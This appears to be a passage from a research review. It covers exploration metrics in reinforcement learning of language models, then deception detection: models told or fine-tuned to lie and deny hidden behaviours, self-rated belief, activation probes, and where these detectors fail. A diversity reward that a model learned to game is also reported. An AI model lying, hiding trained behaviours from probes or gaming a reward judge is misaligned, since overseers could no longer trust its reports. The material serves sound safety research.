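*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified the tokens that models use to plan a solution. Most of them were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were used for planning. Many of the others reflected variation in phrasing or calculation that left the overall approach unchanged. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where the model is uncertain whether to write "company" or "company's". To test directly whether such a choice affects the rest of the solution, the paper proposes substituting one candidate for the other and letting the model continue from each. This takes far more computation than measuring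 entropy.

High-entropy tokens also make poor starting points for a search. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) had a model write solutions, then generate new continuations from selected points in each one. The last column in the table shows how much continuations from the same point differed, measured by the average distance between their embeddings.

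| Where new continuations started | Chance of at least one correct solution (%) | Difference between continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Random points | 10.0 | 0.080 |
| Evenly spaced points | 13.3 | 0.085 |
| Tokens with the highest entropy | 12.0 | 0.107 |
| Sentences with the highest average entropy | 17.3 | 0.105 |

Branching at the highest-entropy tokens produced the most varied continuations but fewer successes than spacing the branch points evenly. These tokens tend to cluster in a few uncertain passages, so the search kept branching in the same places. Entropy was a useful guide to where to branch only when it was averaged over whole sentences, which spread the branch points out and gave the best result.

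### Entropy as a warning of collapse

A measure that doesn't track exploration can still warn that a training run is failing. The case for watching low entropy rests on how GRPO learns. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes $g$ responses to it, the expected variance of the rewards is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

In groups of eight responses, the reward variance within a group averages 0.22 at a success rate of 50% and 0.017 at 2%. Below a success rate of 8.3%, more than half of all groups contain no correct response and give GRPO no training signal. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes how low entropy can start and then sustain this loss of signal. Entropy collapsed more severely in models with more fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The paper recommends monitoring how fast entropy falls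 in the first steps of training, because a single measurement beforehand can be misleading.

Rising entropy can also be a warning sign. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) found that in runs where rewards collapsed, entropy rose sharply as the collapse began, across different models and datasets. Suppressing the tokens expected to raise entropy most made training more stable, while suppressing those expected to lower it most made the collapse happen sooner. A developer who regarded high entropy as healthy exploration would have misread these runs. *What Broke & Why* more sensibly recommends keeping entropy within a middle range.

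Even then, entropy doesn't identify the cause of a problem. In the six-objective study, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov model fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between two checkpoints 400 steps apart. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format had dropped from 95% to 1%. Yu, Li and Wu recommend reading entropy together with response length and the variance of the rewards, which take almost no extra work to log.

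### Pass@k

Since exploration is supposed to lead to new successes, many researchers measure those successes instead, using pass@k. For one problem with a success rate of $P$ per attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-P)^k$$

Pass@8 depends only on the success rate. In the invented example, it rises from 83% to almost 100% when the success rate goes from 20% to 80%, whether the model still produces all four correct solutions or only one.

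Pass@k is more informative when researchers average it over many problems and use a large $k$, because it then approximates the share of problems that the model can solve at all. If training had enabled a model to solve new problems, its pass@64 should have risen. In the six-objective study, accuracy on MATH500 rose by 12 to 41 percentage points, but the smaller model's best pass@64 after training was 93.6%, up from 92.8%, and the larger model's was 94.8%, the same as before. Training mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve. However, with pass@64 already this close to 100%, MATH500 left little room to detect newly solvable problems.

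### Effective entropy

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, keep entropy but count only right responses. They define effective entropy as

$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} p(y)\ln p(y) = p_+H(Y\mid R=1) - p_+\ln p_+$$

Wrong responses contribute nothing to effective entropy, so a model can't raise it by producing more varied wrong responses. In one comparison, a method that reweights advantages caused a late surge in token entropy while accuracy levelled off or fell. The resulting model had lower effective entropy than one trained with an ordinary entropy bonus, which suggests that the surge came from wrong responses.

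Fu and colleagues also used effective entropy as a training bonus. Only correct responses get the bonus, and it is larger for less probable responses. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two models.

| Training method | 1.5B (%) | 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.4 | 58.9 |
| With an ordinary entropy bonus | 48.7 | 59.2 |
| With the same extra push for every right response | 49.2 | 59.9 |
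| With an effective-entropy bonus | 50.6 | 61.1 |

The third row is a useful control because any extra reward for correct responses might help. That extra reward accounts for less than half of the gain, so favouring improbable correct responses probably matters too. The gain over GRPO appeared in all three training runs at each size.

Effective entropy has two weaknesses as a measure of exploration. It depends on how often the model is correct as well as how varied its correct responses are, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. It is also computed over complete texts, so different wordings of the same proof count as variety. Fu and colleagues therefore checked for new strategies separately. For 441 problems, they took eight correct responses from each 7B model and grouped them by approach, using embeddings calibrated on human judgments. The effective-entropy model averaged 2.68 approaches per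 problem and the GRPO model 2.31. This comparison is better evidence of wider exploration than a rise in effective entropy, because it uses the same number of correct responses from each model.

### Counting distinct correct solutions

Counting solutions has its own trap, which d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, explain. If a share $q_c$ of a model's right responses use solution $c$, the expected number of distinct correct solutions in $k$ attempts is

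$$\sum_c \big[1-(1-Pq_c)^k\big]$$

This also rises with the success rate $P$. They propose a measure that doesn't, the chance that two right responses use different solutions:

$$1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

The table applies all of these measures to the invented example, with an additional case in which two of the four correct solutions survive.

| Measure | 20% right, four solutions | 80% right, four solutions | 80% right, two solutions | 80% right, one solution |
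|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence entropy (nats) | 4.10 | 2.44 | 1.89 | 1.33 |
| Pass@8 | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Effective entropy (nats) | 0.60 | 1.29 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Distinct correct solutions in eight attempts | 1.35 | 3.33 | 1.97 | 1.00 |
| Chance that two right responses differ | 75% | 75% | 50% | 0% |

If a model goes from solving a problem in four ways with a 20% success rate to solving it in two ways with an 80% success rate, it has lost half its solutions. Pass@8, effective entropy and the number of distinct solutions found in a sample still rise. Sequence entropy falls, but it also falls when the model loses no solutions. Only diversity among correct answers stays level when the model keeps its solutions and drops when it loses them. This measure is undefined for a problem the model never solves, and it ignores how often the model succeeds, so it should be reported with pass@k.

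D'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark called ModeBench from tasks with several valid answers, such as colouring a graph. A program checks each response and identifies which solution it contains, so differences in wording don't count. Reinforcement learning made the correct responses of Qwen2.5-3B less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, but after one kind of training it did so for only 22.

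A feedback loop explains the narrowing. Every correct response receives the same reward, so the correct solution the model happens to produce most often is reinforced most and becomes even more common. Once a solution is so rare that it stops appearing in the samples, training can no longer reinforce it.

More capable models also produced little variety in their solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol made eight attempts at each of 128 graph problems and got all 1,024 right, but it gave only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average. Extending the test to 512 attempts per problem added few new solutions. Raising the temperature sometimes produced more distinct solutions, though it could reduce accuracy, so temperature can be more effective than it was for the terminal agent. Combining responses from two different models also covered more solutions than either model did alone.

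Few mathematics problems come with a program that can identify a solution's strategy, so Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* Two solutions count as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently, or take different viewpoints, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. The judge agreed with human labels on 85% of 80 test pairs, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 80%.

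GRPO reduced the number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions from 2.30 to 1.79 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 1.96 to 1.76 for the 7B model. In the same training runs, pass@32 on a separate set of olympiad problems rose by 4 and 5 percentage points. Measuring only pass@k would have shown this improvement but missed the drop in the number of approaches.

A method that rewarded varied wording kept the wording varied but left both models with only 1.52 approaches, fewer than ordinary GRPO did. About 81% of the increase in textual variety late in training came from pairs of solutions that took the same approach.

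Rewarding the approaches themselves is difficult. When Lee and colleagues gave the smaller model a bonus for approaches that a judge considered distinct, the number of approaches fell by 18% according to that judge and by 38% according to a judge not used in training. The model had learned to produce differences that the first judge recognised. By contrast, *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) reports that a similar bonus for uncommon strategies improved pass@k and widened coverage of the strategies that people use, but acknowledges that its judge may be imperfect. Any such method needs testing with a judge that didn't supply the reward.

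D'Aliberti and colleagues avoided using a judge by storing one correct example of each solution the model found and training on all of them equally. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, this gave a 90% higher pass@8 than a standard variant of GRPO and 1.9 times the effective number of correct solutions. The method only preserves solutions the model has already found, so it doesn't directly create new strategies.

Having more solutions isn't valuable in itself, since some may be slower or riskier than others. To test whether the extra solutions were useful, the researchers took eight answers from each model and then changed the task, for example by removing one of the colours. Models that had practised every stored solution were more likely to have an answer that still worked. When none of the eight did, these models needed fewer further attempts to find a valid one.

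## Whether deception shows in output entropy

A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital may be repeating a misconception, guessing, playing a character or lying. The text is the same in all four cases. Sampling more answers can help identify a guess, because guesses tend to vary, but a model can repeat a lie as consistently as a true answer.

### Lies, errors and role-play

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that a model believes is false. A model isn't lying if it repeats a wrong answer it has learned, or if it guesses with no view on the truth. The definition doesn't require intent to mislead. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, study deception, which they define as systematically misleading someone to serve a goal other than informing them truthfully. An advertiser can deceive people in this sense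 using only true statements.

Role-play is harder to classify. A model told to play a flat-earther may take on the character's belief, and then its answers aren't lies by Cooney and colleagues' definition. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) judges every answer against what the model says in its default role as a helpful assistant, because users see the same falsehood either way. By that rule, the flat-earther's answers are lies. The rule makes sense for a safety filter, but it would also count a villain's lines in a story as lies. For research on entropy, the main problem is that the instruction to play a role can change the output distribution by itself.

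### Why entropy might rise or stay low

There are two reasons to expect higher entropy when a model lies. Developers train models to be honest, so honest answers are usually more practised. There are also more false answers than true ones, so a lying model has more to choose from.

People take longer to answer when they lie, which psychologists attribute partly to suppressing the truth and choosing a replacement. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar effect by giving three models 210 multiple-choice questions. Truthful answers took 10% fewer reasoning tokens than lies in Gemma-4-e4b, 51% fewer in GPT-OSS-120B and 68% fewer in Qwen-3.5-9b. But the models also reasoned longer when told to answer without regard for the truth than when told to answer truthfully, and Qwen reasoned even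 longer than when told to lie. Some of the extra reasoning probably came from working out an unusual role. A longer response also doesn't necessarily have higher token entropy, because the extra tokens may be predictable.

The opposite prediction is that a lie has low entropy once an instruction or training has fixed what a model will say, because the false answer is then its most likely answer. Von Klinski and colleagues told three models to give the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions. The wrong answer received more than 99% of the probability that the models gave to the two options, which corresponds to an entropy below 0.06 nats.

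Suppose a model must lie about the capital of Australia. If it picks evenly among five other cities, the entropy over meanings is $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats. If it always says Sydney, the entropy is zero. Any effect of deception on entropy could therefore go in either direction, depending on how many lies are available and whether the model has already chosen one.

### Entropy under instructions to lie

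Asad and colleagues measured token entropy in Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash on three benchmarks:

- ThoughtCrime, from which they took 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each.
- DeceptionBench, from which they took 300 scenarios that give the model a motive to mislead. In one, a salesperson has to describe a counterfeit luxury item so that customers think it is authentic.
- MASK, from which they took 334 items about known facts or disinformation. In one, a user asks for an enthusiastic blog post arguing that birds are government surveillance devices.

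The models answered under five instructions. The neutral instruction was simply to answer, and the persuasive one was to give a correct answer convincingly. The other three were to give a factually incorrect answer and either state it plainly (plain falsehood), make it seem honest (credible falsehood), or make it seem honest and express it with maximum certainty (inflated falsehood).

A separate model, GPT-5-Nano, read each question, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and flagged deceptive responses. On ThoughtCrime, it flagged at most 1% of responses under the neutral and persuasive instructions and 64% to 100% under the three falsehood instructions. Even under the neutral instruction, it flagged 11% to 57% of responses on DeceptionBench and 8% to 27% on MASK. Asad and colleagues call these cases emergent deception. The term fits poorly for scenarios like the counterfeit one,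 where the question itself asks how to mislead people.

The table shows how much two of the falsehood instructions changed mean token entropy, in nats, compared with the neutral instruction on the same items.

| Benchmark and instruction | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThoughtCrime, plain falsehood | −0.135 | +0.155 | +0.042 |
| ThoughtCrime, credible falsehood | −0.055 | +0.226 | +0.073 |
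| DeceptionBench, plain falsehood | −0.452 | +0.146 | −0.008 |
| DeceptionBench, credible falsehood | −0.003 | +0.140 | +0.006 |
| MASK, plain falsehood | +0.125 | +0.098 | +0.004 |
| MASK, credible falsehood | +0.037 | +0.094 | +0.024 |

On DeceptionBench, plain falsehood lowered Qwen's entropy by 0.45 nats and raised GPT-OSS's by 0.15. On MASK, it raised Qwen's entropy. These figures need caution because Asad and colleagues leave the plain-falsehood runs on both benchmarks out of the ranges they give for "same-regime" comparisons, which suggests that something else about those runs differed. Qwen's run on MASK also covered only 99 of the 334 items, and its responses averaged 1,044 tokens, compared with 563 under the neutral instruction.

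ThoughtCrime gives a cleaner comparison and leads to the same conclusion. Plain falsehood lowered entropy in Qwen and raised it in the other two models, and none of the three 95% confidence intervals includes zero. In GPT-OSS, entropy rose under every falsehood instruction on every benchmark. A detector that flags high entropy might therefore work for GPT-OSS, but on ThoughtCrime it would more often flag Qwen's truthful answers than its false ones.

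Even a consistent change in entropy wouldn't be specific to deception. Under the neutral instruction, Qwen's token entropy was 1.05 nats on MASK and 1.22 on DeceptionBench, a difference larger than most of the changes in the table. The "incorrect" answer on ThoughtCrime is also the unethical option, so the instruction changes what the model recommends as well as whether it is honest.

Averaging entropy over a whole response can also hide changes in the final answer. Asad and colleagues included the reasoning in their average, and the words that carry the lie may be a small part of the response. For Qwen on ThoughtCrime, the average probability of the final-answer tokens fell from 0.97 under the neutral instruction to 0.85 for plain falsehoods and 0.79 for credible ones. This indicates less certainty in the answer, even though entropy over the whole response fell. For GPT-OSS, entropy over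 the whole response rose, while the probability of the answer tokens showed almost no change. These figures cover only responses in which the software could locate the final answer.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Asad and colleagues also had each model rate its own answer twice, on ten-category scales. Belief is the model's rating of how likely the answer is to be factually correct, and commitment is its rating of how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged. They separate the two because an honest speaker usually defends what they believe, while a liar may firmly defend a claim they think is false.

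The belief and commitment ratings diverged. On ThoughtCrime, the plain-falsehood instruction lowered Qwen's belief by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its commitment by 0.54. Among deceptive responses on the same benchmark, the demand for maximum certainty raised its average commitment from 0.44 to 0.85, while belief stayed between 0.05 and 0.07. In the counterfeit scenario, under the neutral instruction, Qwen gave its advertising strategy a commitment of 0.75 and a belief of 0.05.

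Commitment may reflect what makes a deceptive answer convincing. Human annotators compared pairs of deceptive responses without seeing the ratings and chose the one more likely to influence them. They picked the higher-commitment response in 37 of the 47 comparisons with a clear choice and unequal commitment. Higher-commitment answers may also differ in wording or content, so this doesn't show that commitment itself persuades people.

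Asad and colleagues tested a detector based on the average probability of the tokens the model generated, a measure closely related to entropy. They did not test entropy itself as a detector. The table gives AUROCs for detecting flagged responses under the neutral and persuasive instructions, neither of which includes a request for a falsehood.

| Sign of deception | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK | GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench |
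|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 | 0.600 |
| Low commitment | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 | 0.504 |
| Low P(True) | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 | – |
| Low token probability | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 | 0.754 |

Low belief was the best sign of deception for Qwen and GLM. Token probability was better for GPT-OSS, but that model had only 33 flagged responses. With all five instructions pooled, the AUROC of low token probability ranged from 0.40 to 0.86 across models and benchmarks. An AUROC below 0.5 means that deceptive responses tend to have more probable tokens, so a user would need to know in advance which direction applies to a given model and task.

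Low belief reached an AUROC of 0.99 for GPT-OSS on ThoughtCrime in the pooled data. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the deceptive responses on that benchmark came from instructions to give a wrong answer, and a model can report low belief just by repeating the instruction. Asad and colleagues therefore showed the models their answers again in a new conversation, without the instruction. Qwen and GPT-OSS still gave their instructed falsehoods on ThoughtCrime an average belief of about 0.05. For deceptive answers that Qwen and GLM had given under the neutral instruction, the averages were 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for answers without a flag. Repeating the instruction therefore doesn't explain most of the result.

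The labels are a more serious weakness. Human annotators judged 94% of the responses flagged by GPT-5-Nano to be deceptive, but three other models agreed with it on only 70% to 82% of a sample of 600 responses. GPT-5-Nano also read the reasoning that came before the belief rating, though not the rating itself. When GPT-OSS wrote its post about birds, its reasoning described the claim as "obviously false", which could influence both the flag and the rating. Part of the high AUROC may therefore come from reasoning that explicitly states that the claim is false.

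The method also depends on a model reporting honestly on an answer it gave dishonestly. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever an irrelevant cue appeared, but not models trained to manipulate their ratings. Six combinations of model and cue met their criteria, with average belief in the false answers ranging from 0.45 to 0.87. Low belief still detected the false answers in five of the six, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.85, and low token probability often did better. In the sixth, belief, commitment and token probability were all close to chance.

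These models may not have been lying. If training changed what they treat as true, their high belief ratings are accurate, and their answers are repeated errors that training produced. Belief ratings can help find answers that a model itself rates as false, but detecting a falsehood that it rates as true requires an outside source. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* offers a setting between these two cases.

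In this 2026 paper, researchers ask heavily censored Chinese models to judge whether their own answers are correct, sometimes presenting the answer as another model's. The falsehoods in these answers come from the models' ordinary training, not from an experimenter's instructions.

### Detectors that read activations

Other detectors examine a model's activations instead of its output. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, proposes a signal called residual rank. At each layer, the activations for all the tokens form a matrix, and its singular values $\sigma_i$, sorted from largest to smallest, measure how strongly the activations extend in different directions. Residual rank is the share outside the eight strongest directions, averaged over layers:

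$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

The hypothesis is that a model has to represent both the truth and the lie when it lies, which should add structure. In tests on three instruction-tuned models, with 18 to 40 facts per model, residual rank was higher for the lie than for the honest answer on every fact. In a bluffing game where models had to invent their own lies, it was also higher for the lie on all 24 facts with one model and all 11 with another.

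The signal only partly distinguishes deception from uncertainty. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, hallucinated answers had an average residual rank of 0.208, compared with 0.176 for honest answers to other questions. The signal separated lies from hallucinations better in the two larger models. Nyoma avoids the problem by comparing a lie with an honest answer to the same question, but someone monitoring a deployed model usually has only one answer.

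Prompt length is another possible explanation, because the prompts that asked for lies were longer. A text of eight tokens has at most eight singular values, so its residual rank is zero, while longer texts can have a higher residual rank. Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length with a repeated filler word, and the lie still scored higher on all 20 facts. However, repeating one word adds much less variety than a role-play instruction does, so this control may be too weak.

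Detectors also need testing on different kinds of lies, and the Liars' Bench benchmark was built for this. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), its lies include denying knowledge of an answer after a user states a harmful purpose, and claiming the opposite of an established self-description in a game. Two of its seven datasets come from models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that two established types of detector performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

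Cooney and colleagues compared prompted and trained lies. They fine-tuned 13 models based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
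| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| A second model that reads the reasoning | – | 0.82 |

The third detector is the closest to output entropy because it uses only the model's output probabilities, and its performance fell to chance. The first two detectors, both probes, declined partly because of the threshold. They still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so they ranked many lies above honest answers, but the cut-off that Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary responses missed most of the lies. Reading the reasoning scored high partly because the researchers kept only trained lies where the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

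That selection was meant to ensure that the models really were lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them believed anything contrary to what they said. In their own models, they looked for signs of a contrary belief in unrelated tasks. One model denied knowing the user's gender but used feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French. This is stronger evidence of a lie than the denial alone, since a model could learn the denial as a fixed response.

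Some activation detectors may also track how probable a response is. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes on Llama 3.3 70B with examples where the context made the false answer more likely than the true one. Two probes separated true from false answers perfectly or nearly perfectly, but the other six had AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.79. On examples where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it, seven of the eight scored below chance. A probe trained on ordinary data can therefore misclassify an expected or instruction-following answer as honest.

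Their remedy was to add training examples in which the model had been told to answer wrongly, so that the true answer was both unlikely and contrary to instructions. The resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters, even when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues elicited these falsehoods with prompts, so the result is weak evidence about lies that a model has learned in training. For those, *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) runs the original model, without the training to lie, on the same transcripts as a control. If a detector separates lies from honest answers only in the activations of the model trained to lie, it is responding to the state of that model and not just to the wording of the text.
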